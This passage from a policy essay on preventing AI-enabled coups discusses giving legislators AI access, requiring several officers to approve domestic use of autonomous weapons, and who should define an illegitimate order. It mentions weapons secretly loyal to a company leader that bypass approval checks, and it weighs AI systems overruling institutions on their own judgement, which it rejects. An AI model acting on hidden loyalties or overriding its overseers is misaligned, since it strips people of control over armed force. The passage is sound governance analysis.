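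The main objection to giving more groups access to powerful AI is that a model strong enough to expose a plot may also be strong enough to help with one, or with a cyberattack, and each new group with access might leak it. But legislators only need models good enough to help them understand what the executive and the companies are doing. Those models can keep their safeguards, and sharing them is much less risky.

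### Splitting command of autonomous weapons

Forethought's rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup is harder to apply than it sounds, because dividing the force can make a coup more likely if each part is still large enough to stage one. Suppose five officers each command a fifth of the machines, and each has an independent 20% chance of joining a coup. If a fifth of the force is enough because the rest stays passive, the chance that at least one officer joins is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, compared with 20% under a single commander.

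Requiring several officers to approve any use of the machines inside the country works better. If three of five must agree, and each independently has a 20% chance of going along, the chance of approval is about 6%. But if the president has picked all five for their loyalty, and each has an 80% chance of going along, it rises to 94%. The legislature or the courts should therefore choose some of the people whose approval is required.

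Armies will object that an enemy could paralyse them by killing or cutting off three officers. Limiting the rule to domestic use answers most of this objection, and software can detect whether a weapon is in Washington more easily than it can determine whether an order is lawful. The rule would still slow the response to an invasion or a terrorist attack at home. It also wouldn't stop a company leader if the weapons were secretly loyal to that leader and could bypass the signature requirement.

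### Who decides what is legitimate

Most of these remedies need a definition of an illegitimate order. If a company writes it, a few private employees decide when a country's AI will disobey its elected president, which makes Hegseth's complaint a serious one. If the president writes it, the definition won't restrain him. A legislature is the best choice to write the definition, provided it acts early. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support strong protections while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power, a reason that weakens once one of them is clearly ahead.

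Even a careful law would leave hard cases. Suppose two candidates both claim to have won an election, and each orders the army's machines to protect the government. If the machines refused both, they would help whoever was already in power. The law could require them to follow the winner certified by the electoral authorities or recognised by the highest court. That would settle most disputes, but it would fail if one candidate had already captured those bodies. Letting an AI overrule them on its own judgement would give it more power than either candidate.
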